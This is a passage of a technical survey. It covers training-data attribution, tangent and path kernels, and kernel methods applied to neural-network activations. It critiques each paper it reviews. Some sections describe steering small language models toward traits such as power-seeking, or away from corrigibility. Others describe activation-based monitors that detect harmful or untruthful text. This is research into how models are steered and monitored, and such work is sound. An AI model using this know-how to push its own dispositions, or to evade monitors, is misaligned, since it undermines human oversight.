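The derivation assumes only that the gradient is zero, so it holds even if training has not found the best possible network. Like the influences for the dog-or-fish network, the sum leaves out how training shaped the earlier layers.

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. For this loss, L′_i = p_i - y_i, where p_i is the predicted probability of the class and y_i is 1 if example i belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. As in kernel ridge regression, an example's weight is its residual divided by a constant.

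Yeh and colleagues tried the method on a network that recognised animals in photographs with over 90% accuracy. For a picture of three grizzly bears, both their method and influence functions returned similar pictures of bears. For a picture of a rhino, their method found images of elephants and zebras that resembled the rhino and counted against the rhino class, while they judged the images from influence functions useless.

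The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that counted most strongly against "antelope". Each of the four showed an antelope but was labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that these labels had led the network to suppress "antelope" when the picture also contained a larger animal.

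The method was also faster than influence functions. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it took about 7 seconds to prepare and 0.1 seconds per test image, while influence functions took 267 seconds per image. Influence functions also gave no ranking for over 30% of the test images, because the computed influence of every training image was zero.

### The same list for a whole class

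The formula requires a penalty on the last layer. If a network was trained without one, Yeh and colleagues train a new last layer with a penalty to imitate the old one. On CIFAR-10, the outputs of the old and new layers were almost perfectly correlated. But *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) found that the explanations depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. For one test image, four values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1 gave three different top training images.

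This is a problem because an example's weight measures how poorly the new layer imitates the old network on that example. The new layer learns from the old network's probabilities instead of the labels, so the weight is the old probability minus the new one, divided by 2λn.

Sui and colleagues also found that the explanations hardly depended on the test image. Four images with the same predicted class had the same top three training images, in the same order. This happens because the weights vary far more than the similarities. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 for most training examples and 0.1 for a few difficult ones. The difficult examples then have 900 times the weight. Similarities between images of one class might differ by only a factor of two or three, so the difficult examples rank highest for every test image in that class.

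This weakens the antelope result. The method tends to repeat images within a class, so the four images could recur in 12 explanations without having caused the errors. Finding their confusing labels was useful for cleaning the data, but to show that the labels caused the 12 errors, someone would have to correct them and retrain the network.

Sui and colleagues proposed a repair that needs no penalty. They start from the trained weights θ, where the total gradient is about zero, and take one small step uphill to nearby weights θ*. If the gradient changes roughly linearly between the two, then

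θ ≈ θ* - (1/n) Σ H⁻¹ ∇L_i(θ*),

where H is the Hessian of the average loss at θ*. The dot product with h(x) again gives one term per training example. Different test images in a class now had different lists, and the lists barely changed with the size of the step. When the researchers flipped 20% to 30% of the training labels, the new method did up to 3% better than the original at finding them.

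The repair has a drawback that Sui and colleagues do not discuss. The term θ*·h(x) does not belong to any training example, so they divide it equally among all of them. The other terms add up to only (θ - θ*)·h(x), which is small because θ* has to be close to θ. Nearly all of the prediction is therefore divided equally among the examples, and only the small remainder determines their ranking. As Sui and colleagues note, their formula is very similar to that of influence functions, which may be why the ranking is still useful.

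In 2023, *On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs* extended the objection to other methods that measure how sensitive the last layer is to each training example. It reports that deep networks behave like support vector machines, so these methods tend to explain the class instead of the individual prediction. This fits the formula for the weights, because p_i approaches y_i for most examples as training continues, and only examples near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it keep a noticeable weight. The paper recommends explaining a prediction with examples for which the network makes similar predictions. These show which inputs the network treats alike, but they may have had little effect on its training.

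### A similarity taken from the trained network

Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, also choose examples by similarity, but they derive the kernel from the network. Their method, HD-Explain, describes a labelled image a by a list s(a). The list contains the gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the pixels, followed by the log-probabilities of all the classes. It then combines these lists with an ordinary kernel k:

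κ(a, b) = k(a, b) s(a)·s(b) + s(a)·∇_b k(a, b) + s(b)·∇_a k(a, b) + ∇_a·∇_b k(a, b).

This is a Stein kernel, which statisticians use to test whether data fit a distribution. To explain a prediction, HD-Explain gives the new image its predicted label and returns the training images with the highest κ. The first term is large when two images are similar and the network responds to them similarly.

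For a CIFAR-10 image, the list has 3,082 numbers: 3,072 for the pixels' colour values and 10 for the classes. Methods that compare gradients with respect to the parameters need one number per parameter, often millions. One such method, TracIn, adds up the dot products of training and test gradients over checkpoints saved during training. Sarvmaili and colleagues report that HD-Explain is more precise, more consistent and faster than TracIn, representer points and influence functions, although they proposed several of the measures used in the comparison.

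The derivation treats class labels as continuous numbers and all images in the dataset as equally likely. Sarvmaili and colleagues admit that the second assumption looks hasty but consider it acceptable for explanations. A more basic limitation is that κ has no dual weights and its values do not add up to the prediction. HD-Explain can therefore find relevant examples but cannot measure how much each one contributed to the prediction.

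### The tangent kernel

The tangent kernel extends the comparison to every layer. For a network f with parameters w, it is

K_w(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′).

The tangent kernel represents each input by the gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters. Two inputs are similar if the same small changes to the parameters would move both outputs in the same direction. A small gradient step on one example changes the prediction at x in proportion to the tangent kernel between that example and x.

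For the linear model f(x) = wx, the gradient with respect to w is x, so the kernel is xx′ whatever w is. For f(x) = uvx, the gradient with respect to (u, v) is (vx, ux) and the kernel is (u² + v²)xx′, which changes as training changes u and v. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 have a similarity of 4 when u = v = 1 and 16 when u = v = 2.

In extremely wide networks, each parameter changes so little during training that the kernel stays almost fixed. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) lists the kernel machines that are equivalent to infinitely wide networks for several loss functions, and bounds the difference when the width is finite. However, Guo, He and Morel (2026) stress in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the equivalence does not hold for finite networks, and that the best networks clearly outperform the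 corresponding fixed kernels.

### Gradient descent as a sum over examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that a network does not have to be wide. Suppose the training steps are so small that the parameters move continuously, at the rate dw/dt = -Σ L′_i ∇f(x_i). By the chain rule, the prediction at x then changes at the rate

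df(x)/dt = -Σ L′_i(t) K_t(x, x_i),

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) - Σ ∫ L′_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt,

where f₀ is the network before training. To turn this into a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, x_i) as the integral of K_t(x, x_i) over training, then multiplies and divides each term by it:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ a_i K(x, x_i).

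The weight a_i is the average of -L′_i over training, weighted toward times when the tangent kernel between x and x_i was large.

Domingos concludes that a network's parameters are "a superposition of the training examples", and that knowing this makes deep networks much easier to interpret. On this account, deep networks only compare new items with stored ones, which calls into question the common view that they discover new representations.

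The difficulty is that the weights a_i depend on the input x. Domingos mentions this in a remark after the proof. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find such weights hard to interpret and point out that only the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine.

Suppose training lasts two units of time. The network underestimates the target of one training example in the first unit (-L′ = 1) and overestimates it in the second (-L′ = -0.5). The table shows how this example changes the predictions at two test points.

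| Test point | Tangent kernel, first unit | Tangent kernel, second unit | Path kernel | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.95 | +0.86 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | -0.40 | -0.36 |

The path kernel gives both test points the same similarity to the training example, yet the example raises one prediction and lowers the other. This cannot happen in an ordinary kernel machine, where an example has the same weight for every test point. In the rewritten network, the weight may not exist. If the tangent kernel were 1 in the first unit and -1 in the second, the path kernel would be zero but the contribution would be 1.5, which no weight multiplied by zero can produce.

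If the weights can vary with x, writing a network as a kernel machine explains little, because suitable weights could put almost any function into this form. The contributions of the training examples are more informative because they measure how much each example moved the prediction during training. If the tangent kernel stays fixed, it can be taken outside the integral. The weight on example i is then -∫ L′_i dt for every x, and the network is an ordinary kernel machine plus its initial function f₀.

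The contributions also depend on the training run. Different starting parameters lead to a different path through training, which can change an example's contribution even if the trained network makes the same predictions.

Domingos also uses the result to explain why networks often fail on inputs far from their training data. Courtois and colleagues tested this by training a network to fill in the outlines of shapes. It was almost perfect on shapes like those in training but failed on a more complicated one. They then designed a small network for a one-dimensional version of the task, filling in a row of 128 cells between marked boundaries. After training on rows with 10 boundaries, it had an error of about one in ten million on rows with 20, so it had learned the general rule. Even a slight change to its design stopped it from learning the rule. The formula applies to networks whether or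 not they learn a rule, so it cannot explain the difference.

### Exact versions for real training

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the formula is only approximate. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the error. A training step moves the parameters in a straight line from w_s to w_{s+1}. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the prediction equals the average gradient along this line, ḡ_s(x), times the movement:

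f_{s+1}(x) - f_s(x) = -ε Σ L′_i ∇f_s(x_i)·ḡ_s(x),

where ε is the step size. Adding up all the steps gives an exact sum over training examples. On artificial data, the sum matched a small network to machine precision when Bell and colleagues averaged the gradient over 100 points per step. On images of handwritten digits, a single point per step gave a poor match, and they used 200.

In general, the result is one kernel machine for each training step. To combine these into one, Bell and colleagues treat the log-probabilities as the network's outputs. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is then constant, so every training example has the same weight. How well the network fits an example affects the kernel rather than the weight, because the gradient of the correct log-probability shrinks as the fit improves. They also need two feature maps, so the same image has different features as a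 training example and as a test example. The result meets the definition of a kernel machine, but nobody could write down its kernel without first training the network.

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extended the exact sum to AdamW, an optimiser widely used to train language models. The sum then needs an extra term for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters and does not come from any training example. With 100 points per step, it reproduced every classification by three small networks, but with 10 points it reproduced only 74.8% of those by a transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In that transformer, the influence of training problems on test problems came to follow a cycle based on these remainders, so the contributions reflected something the network had learned.

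They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, by simulating one update at each of 37 saved stages of its training. The sum reproduced the average change in loss with an error of less than 0.01%. This shows that the arithmetic works for a large model, but the test did not trace the model's predictions back to the four trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data.

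Other extensions are less exact. Guo and colleagues cover several optimisers that use random batches of data, but their result holds only for the average prediction and has an error that grows with the step size. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a correction for curvature.

Eichin and colleagues tested their scores for training examples against retrained networks. The scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than a method called TRAK, but none of the methods did well. The reason is probably the same as in the three-point model. A contribution measures how far an example moved the prediction along the path that training actually took. Without the example, training would have taken a different path, and the other examples would have moved the prediction by different amounts.

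### From the tangent kernel to predictions about retraining

TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, uses the tangent kernel to estimate what retraining would do. For a classifier, it has five steps:

1. Replace the trained network with its linear approximation around the final parameters. Training then becomes logistic regression, with each example's gradient as its input.
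2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, φ_i. This roughly preserves the dot products, and therefore the tangent kernel.
3. Score each training example with a simplified formula for the effect of deleting it from a logistic regression: φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i (1 - p_i). Here Φ is the matrix of all the shortened gradients, and p_i is the probability of the correct class.
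4. Average over several networks trained on random subsets of the data.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The factor 1 - p_i is the residual that also appears in representer points. The inverse matrix accounts for the other training examples, as the inverse Hessian does in influence functions. TRAK uses only the kernel at the end of training, so it assumes that the network would respond to small changes in the data much as a linear model would.

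Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodeling score, which has become a standard test. Researchers retrain the network on many random subsets of the training data. They add up the scores of the examples in each subset, then calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained networks' outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing would give 0. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and trained five networks per subset to average out random differences.

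On this test, TRAK could match datamodels while using 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. Datamodels fit the scores directly to the results of many thousands of retrained networks. The comparison covered image classifiers and the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

Only additive scores can do well on the test. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the model succeeds only if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Training on groups 1 and 3 or on groups 2 and 4 works, while training on groups 1 and 2 or on groups 3 and 4 fails. No additive scores can rank these four cases correctly, because the scores of the two pairs that work sum to the same total as the scores of the two pairs that fail. Random differences between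 training runs also affect the test results, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for them.

### Training-data attribution for language models

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give every training example a weight of 1 and calculate, without a linear approximation of the network, how the final output would change if that weight changed slightly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes this derivative, the metagradient, as a gradient taken through the entire training procedure. It therefore includes how an early example changes the network's response to later ones, an effect that path-kernel contributions leave out. To predict the effect of deleting a set of examples, MAGIC adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign.

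Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method by deleting random sets of 1% of the training data and comparing predicted losses with actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with their own software. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and compared the predictions for 50 test passages with the results from 400 retrained models.

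| Method | Approach | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Approximates training by a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at the final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Part of this gap may arise because the methods predict different things. MAGIC predicts how one training run would have turned out, with the same starting parameters and order of data. Most other methods are designed to predict the average over many runs, so they cannot capture anything specific to one run. MAGIC also requires the output to change smoothly with the weights of the examples, and some standard training procedures must be adjusted to meet this requirement.

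MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through training for each prediction it explains, and each pass takes an amount of compute comparable to training itself. It requires the model's intermediate states from training too. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final version, so outsiders can apply MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning of those models. Quirke and colleagues recommend TrackStar for very large training sets, although it had the lowest correlation in their test.

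They also used MAGIC to find which tokens a model had learned about biological hazards from. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of potentially hazardous knowledge. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

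## Kernel methods applied to the activations of neural networks

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a given input. The image features in the dog-or-fish classifier are one example. Researchers can treat each layer's activations as a new dataset and apply a separate kernel method to them, without changing the trained network. They can then study how simple a task looks at each layer, or which direction in the activations is associated with a concept such as toxicity. The results may depend on the kernel as well as the network.

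### Counting the components that a task needs

*On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces* (Braun, Buhmann and Müller, 2008) counts the kernel components that carry information about the labels. Let u_i be the i-th eigenvector of the kernel matrix, scaled to length 1, and y the vector of labels. The projection z_i = u_iᵀy measures how much of the labels lies along component i.

If the kernel suits the task, the predictable part of the labels provably falls almost entirely on the leading kernel principal components. Random errors in the labels are unrelated to the inputs, so they spread evenly over all the components. The projections of the labels should therefore be large on the leading components and small and roughly constant on the rest.

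To find the drop, relevant dimension estimation fits one variance, σ₁², to the first d projections and another, σ₂², to the rest. Each variance is the average squared projection in its group. The most likely d minimises

(d/n) log σ₁² + ((n - d)/n) log σ₂².

For the projections 3, -2, 0.5, -0.4, 0.6 and -0.5, this gives 0.37 for d = 1, -0.29 for d = 2 and 0.06 for d = 3. The value is lowest at d = 2, so the estimate is two components. Keeping only these two components of the labels gives cleaned labels, whose distance from the original labels estimates the noise.

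The two numbers can help explain why a model predicts badly. Braun and colleagues compared a fast-oscillating curve with little noise to a simple curve with a lot of noise. The table gives errors and noise as a share of the variance of the labels.

| Data | Test error | Components | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex curve, 100 points | 43.7% | 50 | 16.1% |
| Noisy curve, 100 points | 44.4% | 9 | 40.7% |
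| Complex curve, 1,000 points | 2.4% | 142 | 2.0% |

With 100 points, the test errors are almost the same, but the complex curve needs far more components. More data solves the problem for the complex curve but would do little for the noisy one. The estimates for the complex curve are rough, though. The true noise is about 2%, and 50 components is the most the method allows for 100 points. A second version, which chooses d by leave-one-out error, found 25 components and 40.6% noise, so its noise estimate alone would not distinguish the two problems.

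The count also depends on the kernel. In one of their datasets, the task is to predict whether a DNA sequence contains a splice site. When they coded the four letters as the numbers 1 to 4, a Gaussian kernel needed 87 components and had a test error of 12.9%. When they coded each letter as four yes-or-no variables, it needed 11 and had an error of 7.6%. The weighted-degree kernel had the lowest error, 5.5%, but needed 29 components. The sequences were the same each time, so the count describes how well a kernel fits a task.

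### Following a task through the layers

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, used the same idea to study small image networks. They put a Gaussian kernel on the output of each layer, fitted a linear classifier to the first d kernel components, and plotted its error against d. They looked at the whole curve rather than choosing a single d by likelihood.

Montavon and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs: an ordinary network, one first trained to model the images without labels, and a convolutional network. The same number of kernel principal components gave a lower error at each successive layer. The researchers conclude that deep networks build simpler and more accurate representations of a task from layer to layer.

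This result is weaker than it looks because the layers were measured on the same images that had trained the network. The images were split in two to test the linear classifier, but the network had already learned from the labels of both halves, down to a training error of 2.5%, so its last layer had to separate them well. The ordinary network was wrong on 48.1% of new photographs, even after training on the full dataset.

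A second experiment avoids this problem. The networks were trained without the class labels, only to detect whether an image was upside down, and each layer was then tested on how well it represented the original classes. The early layers of the pretrained and convolutional networks improved on the raw pixels, while those of the ordinary network did not. But the comparison didn't include untrained networks, so some of the convolutional network's advantage may come from its design rather than its training.

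"Simple" here also means simple for a Gaussian kernel. Montavon and colleagues point out that this kernel can't efficiently represent the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the image. A layer that removes differences in position therefore makes the task look simpler.

### Curved paths through a language model

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations while it generates text. The usual method takes the average activation for texts that show a behaviour, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. This assumes that the same direction works everywhere in activation space. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that it often doesn't, and use kernel PCA to steer along curves.

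Their evidence for curvature comes from autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct the activation from it. For each concept, they took 500 random pairs of activations and computed the shortest path between the two codes in each pair, measuring its length in activation space. They then divided this length by the straight-line distance between the codes. The ratio was often well above 1 for all four concepts, so they conclude that the geometry is not straight.

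But the two distances are in different units. If the activations lay on a flat sheet and the decoder multiplied every code by 5, the ratio would be 5 for every pair. The ratio could also vary between pairs on a flat sheet if the decoder stretched some regions more than others. A better test would divide the path length by the straight-line distance between the two activations. That ratio is 1 on a flat sheet and 1.57 for opposite points on a circle.

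Curveball Steering has four steps:

1. Run kernel PCA on activations from example texts, using a polynomial kernel of degree two or three, and keep 20 components.
2. Find the direction between the average positions of the two classes on these components.
3. While the model writes, compute the current activation's position, convert it back to an activation, and store the residual, which is the part that the conversion loses.
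4. Move the position along the direction, convert the result back, and add the residual.

The conversion is approximate because most points in feature space have no exact pre-image. For language models, Raval and colleagues describe a map learned by kernel ridge regression.

The residual cancels the conversion's error at the starting point, so the change to the activation is the difference between two converted positions. If the conversion summed fixed vectors weighted by the positions, as in the method of N'konzi and Klus, this difference would be the same for every activation, and steering would follow a straight direction even with a nonlinear kernel. Any curve in the path therefore depends on how the researchers convert positions back.

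They tested the method on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows show the largest increase in the probability of choosing an answer that matches the behaviour, and the last four show the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model gave. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction or shutdown.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
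|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Self-aware | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball had the stronger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons, the linear direction did in five, and they tied in one. The abstract's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering fits the multiple-choice results much better than the results for written answers, where the linear direction made Llama far more humorous and rude than Curveball did. These scores measure the strength of the effect; they don't measure whether the text stayed coherent.

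The linear baseline is a difference of averages, with no components, conversion or residual, so the comparison can't show which part of Curveball helped. Running the same four steps with a kernel of degree one would isolate the effect of the curved kernel.

Raval and colleagues did include a control with known curvature, in which they placed two classes of artificial points on spheres and steered from one class to the other. On strongly curved spheres, Curveball stayed about three times closer to the data than linear steering. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the control. In this test the conversion returned a weighted average of training points, which can't be far from the data. The more curved spheres were also smaller, with radii from 100 down to 0.5 over the range tested, so a step of the same length overshot much more.

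They also grouped the language-model activations into clusters and found that each cluster had its own best direction. This could happen without any curvature. If a cluster lies off to one side of its class and the matching activations in the other class are less extreme, the direction from the cluster to those activations points partly back towards the middle.

### Kernel machines that learn their own similarity

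An ordinary Gaussian kernel gives every activation the same importance. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced recursive feature machines, which learn from the labels what should count as similar. Their kernel is

k_M(x, z) = exp(-γ √((x - z)ᵀ M (x - z))),

where the matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards distance. Training starts with M equal to the identity matrix and repeats two steps. The first fits kernel regression to the labels, which gives a function f(x) = Σ α_i k_M(x_i, x). The second replaces M by the average gradient outer product,

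M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

Suppose the gradients at two training examples are (2, 0.2) and (-2, 0.2). The new M has 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a difference of 1 in the first variable now counts as much as a difference of 10 in the second. A plain average of the gradients would be (0, 0.2), which gives the first variable no weight because its slopes cancel.

The diagonal of M shows how strongly each variable affects the prediction, and the other entries show which variables act together. The top eigenvector is the direction along which the prediction changes most. The fitted model is still a weighted sum over training examples, so each prediction can also be split into contributions from those examples. But M, like the gene ranking from KPCA-IG, is an average without signs, and it can hide a variable that matters for only a few examples.

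On 121 tabular classification tasks, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kind of kernel without a learned M. The improvement is modest, but the comparison isolates the effect of the learned similarity, which the Curveball study did not do.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also propose that deep networks learn in the same way. They compared M with W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the weight matrix of a network's first layer. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the top eigenvectors of the two matrices had a correlation above 0.99, even though the kernel machine never used the network. They also compared each layer's weights with the average gradient outer product of the network itself, and found a median correlation above 0.85 on the tabular tasks. Some of this second agreement is automatic, because by the chain rule a network's gradient with respect to its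 input is always W₁ᵀ times another vector, so both matrices contain the same weights.

The general claim remains a conjecture, although Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove it in special cases. In *FACT*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues call it an educated guess and say it is unclear when it might fail. Mikhail Belkin is an author of both papers. A member of the original team says in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?* that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what matters.

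Two experiments tested whether the matrix identifies what a model uses. One network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, and its average gradient outer product highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. In the other experiment, the researchers added a small star, whose colour indicated the class, to pictures of planes and trucks. As a recursive feature machine updated M, the matrix began to highlight the star and test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%. This is good evidence that M can reveal a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is always in the same place.

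### Detecting concepts in language models

In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), Beaglehole and colleagues applied recursive feature machines to language models. For each layer, they fitted one machine to the activations for texts labelled for a concept, and took the top eigenvector of M as the concept's direction. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses it by correlation with the labels.

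The table shows F1 scores for detecting three kinds of text from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using the best single layer for each method. The last two rows show the scores when a language model judges the text directly.

| Method | Harmful | Toxic | Untruthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.907 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.683 | 0.907 |
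| Asking Llama | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

Detecting harmful and toxic text from activations clearly worked better than asking a model about the text, but the kernel was not always the reason. Across three models and three datasets, the recursive feature machine beat both linear methods in four of nine cases, lost to at least one of them in four and tied in one. Combining layers helped. The best combination with a recursive feature machine beat the best purely linear one in six of nine cases, by at most 0.042, and lost in the other three by 0.005 or less. This comparison favored the recursive feature machine, because its best result was chosen from three versions and the linear one from two.

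Later work has used the directions for other purposes. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested them as concept monitors on 11 tasks, with at most 100 prompts for training and 100 for testing. It reports that the directions worked well for both monitoring and steering, whereas those from fine-tuning were mainly good for steering. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) applied the method to the 48 layers of a music generator, using schedules to vary a direction's strength during the piece.

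### Network or kernel?

A flexible detector can learn something that the network never computed. Suppose one activation is +1 for French text and -1 for other text, and another is +1 for questions and -1 for statements. A Gaussian kernel machine can learn to detect texts that are French or questions but not both, even if the network doesn't use that combination. The average gradient outer product would then give both activations equal weight, and its top eigenvector would be arbitrary.

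*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* avoids much of this problem by projecting activations onto one direction per layer and fitting a linear model to the results. The kernel helps find the direction but isn't used in the final detection. If the detector works on new prompts, the direction separates those prompts in the network's activations. The direction may still reflect something superficial, such as rude words in the prompt, and comparing the detector with others that use the same activations can't rule this out. An untrained network or a simple word count would be a more useful baseline.

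Steering tests whether changing the activations along a direction changes the output. Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama what Newton is known for, and steering with a direction from a recursive feature machine changed the answer from one about the physicist Isaac Newton to one about the American football player Cam Newton. They note that a direction can separate two classes without turning one into the other, so a direction that does both is more convincing than one that only detects.

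They also compared five ways of finding directions, including linear regression and ordinary PCA. For rewriting Python programs in JavaScript, recursive feature machines did best and PCA never produced a valid program. For translation into Chinese, German and Spanish, all five did about equally well. Four of the five use no kernel, so the language directions are unlikely to be artefacts of a kernel. There is no similar evidence for the curves in Curveball Steering, which Raval and colleagues found with only one family of kernels.
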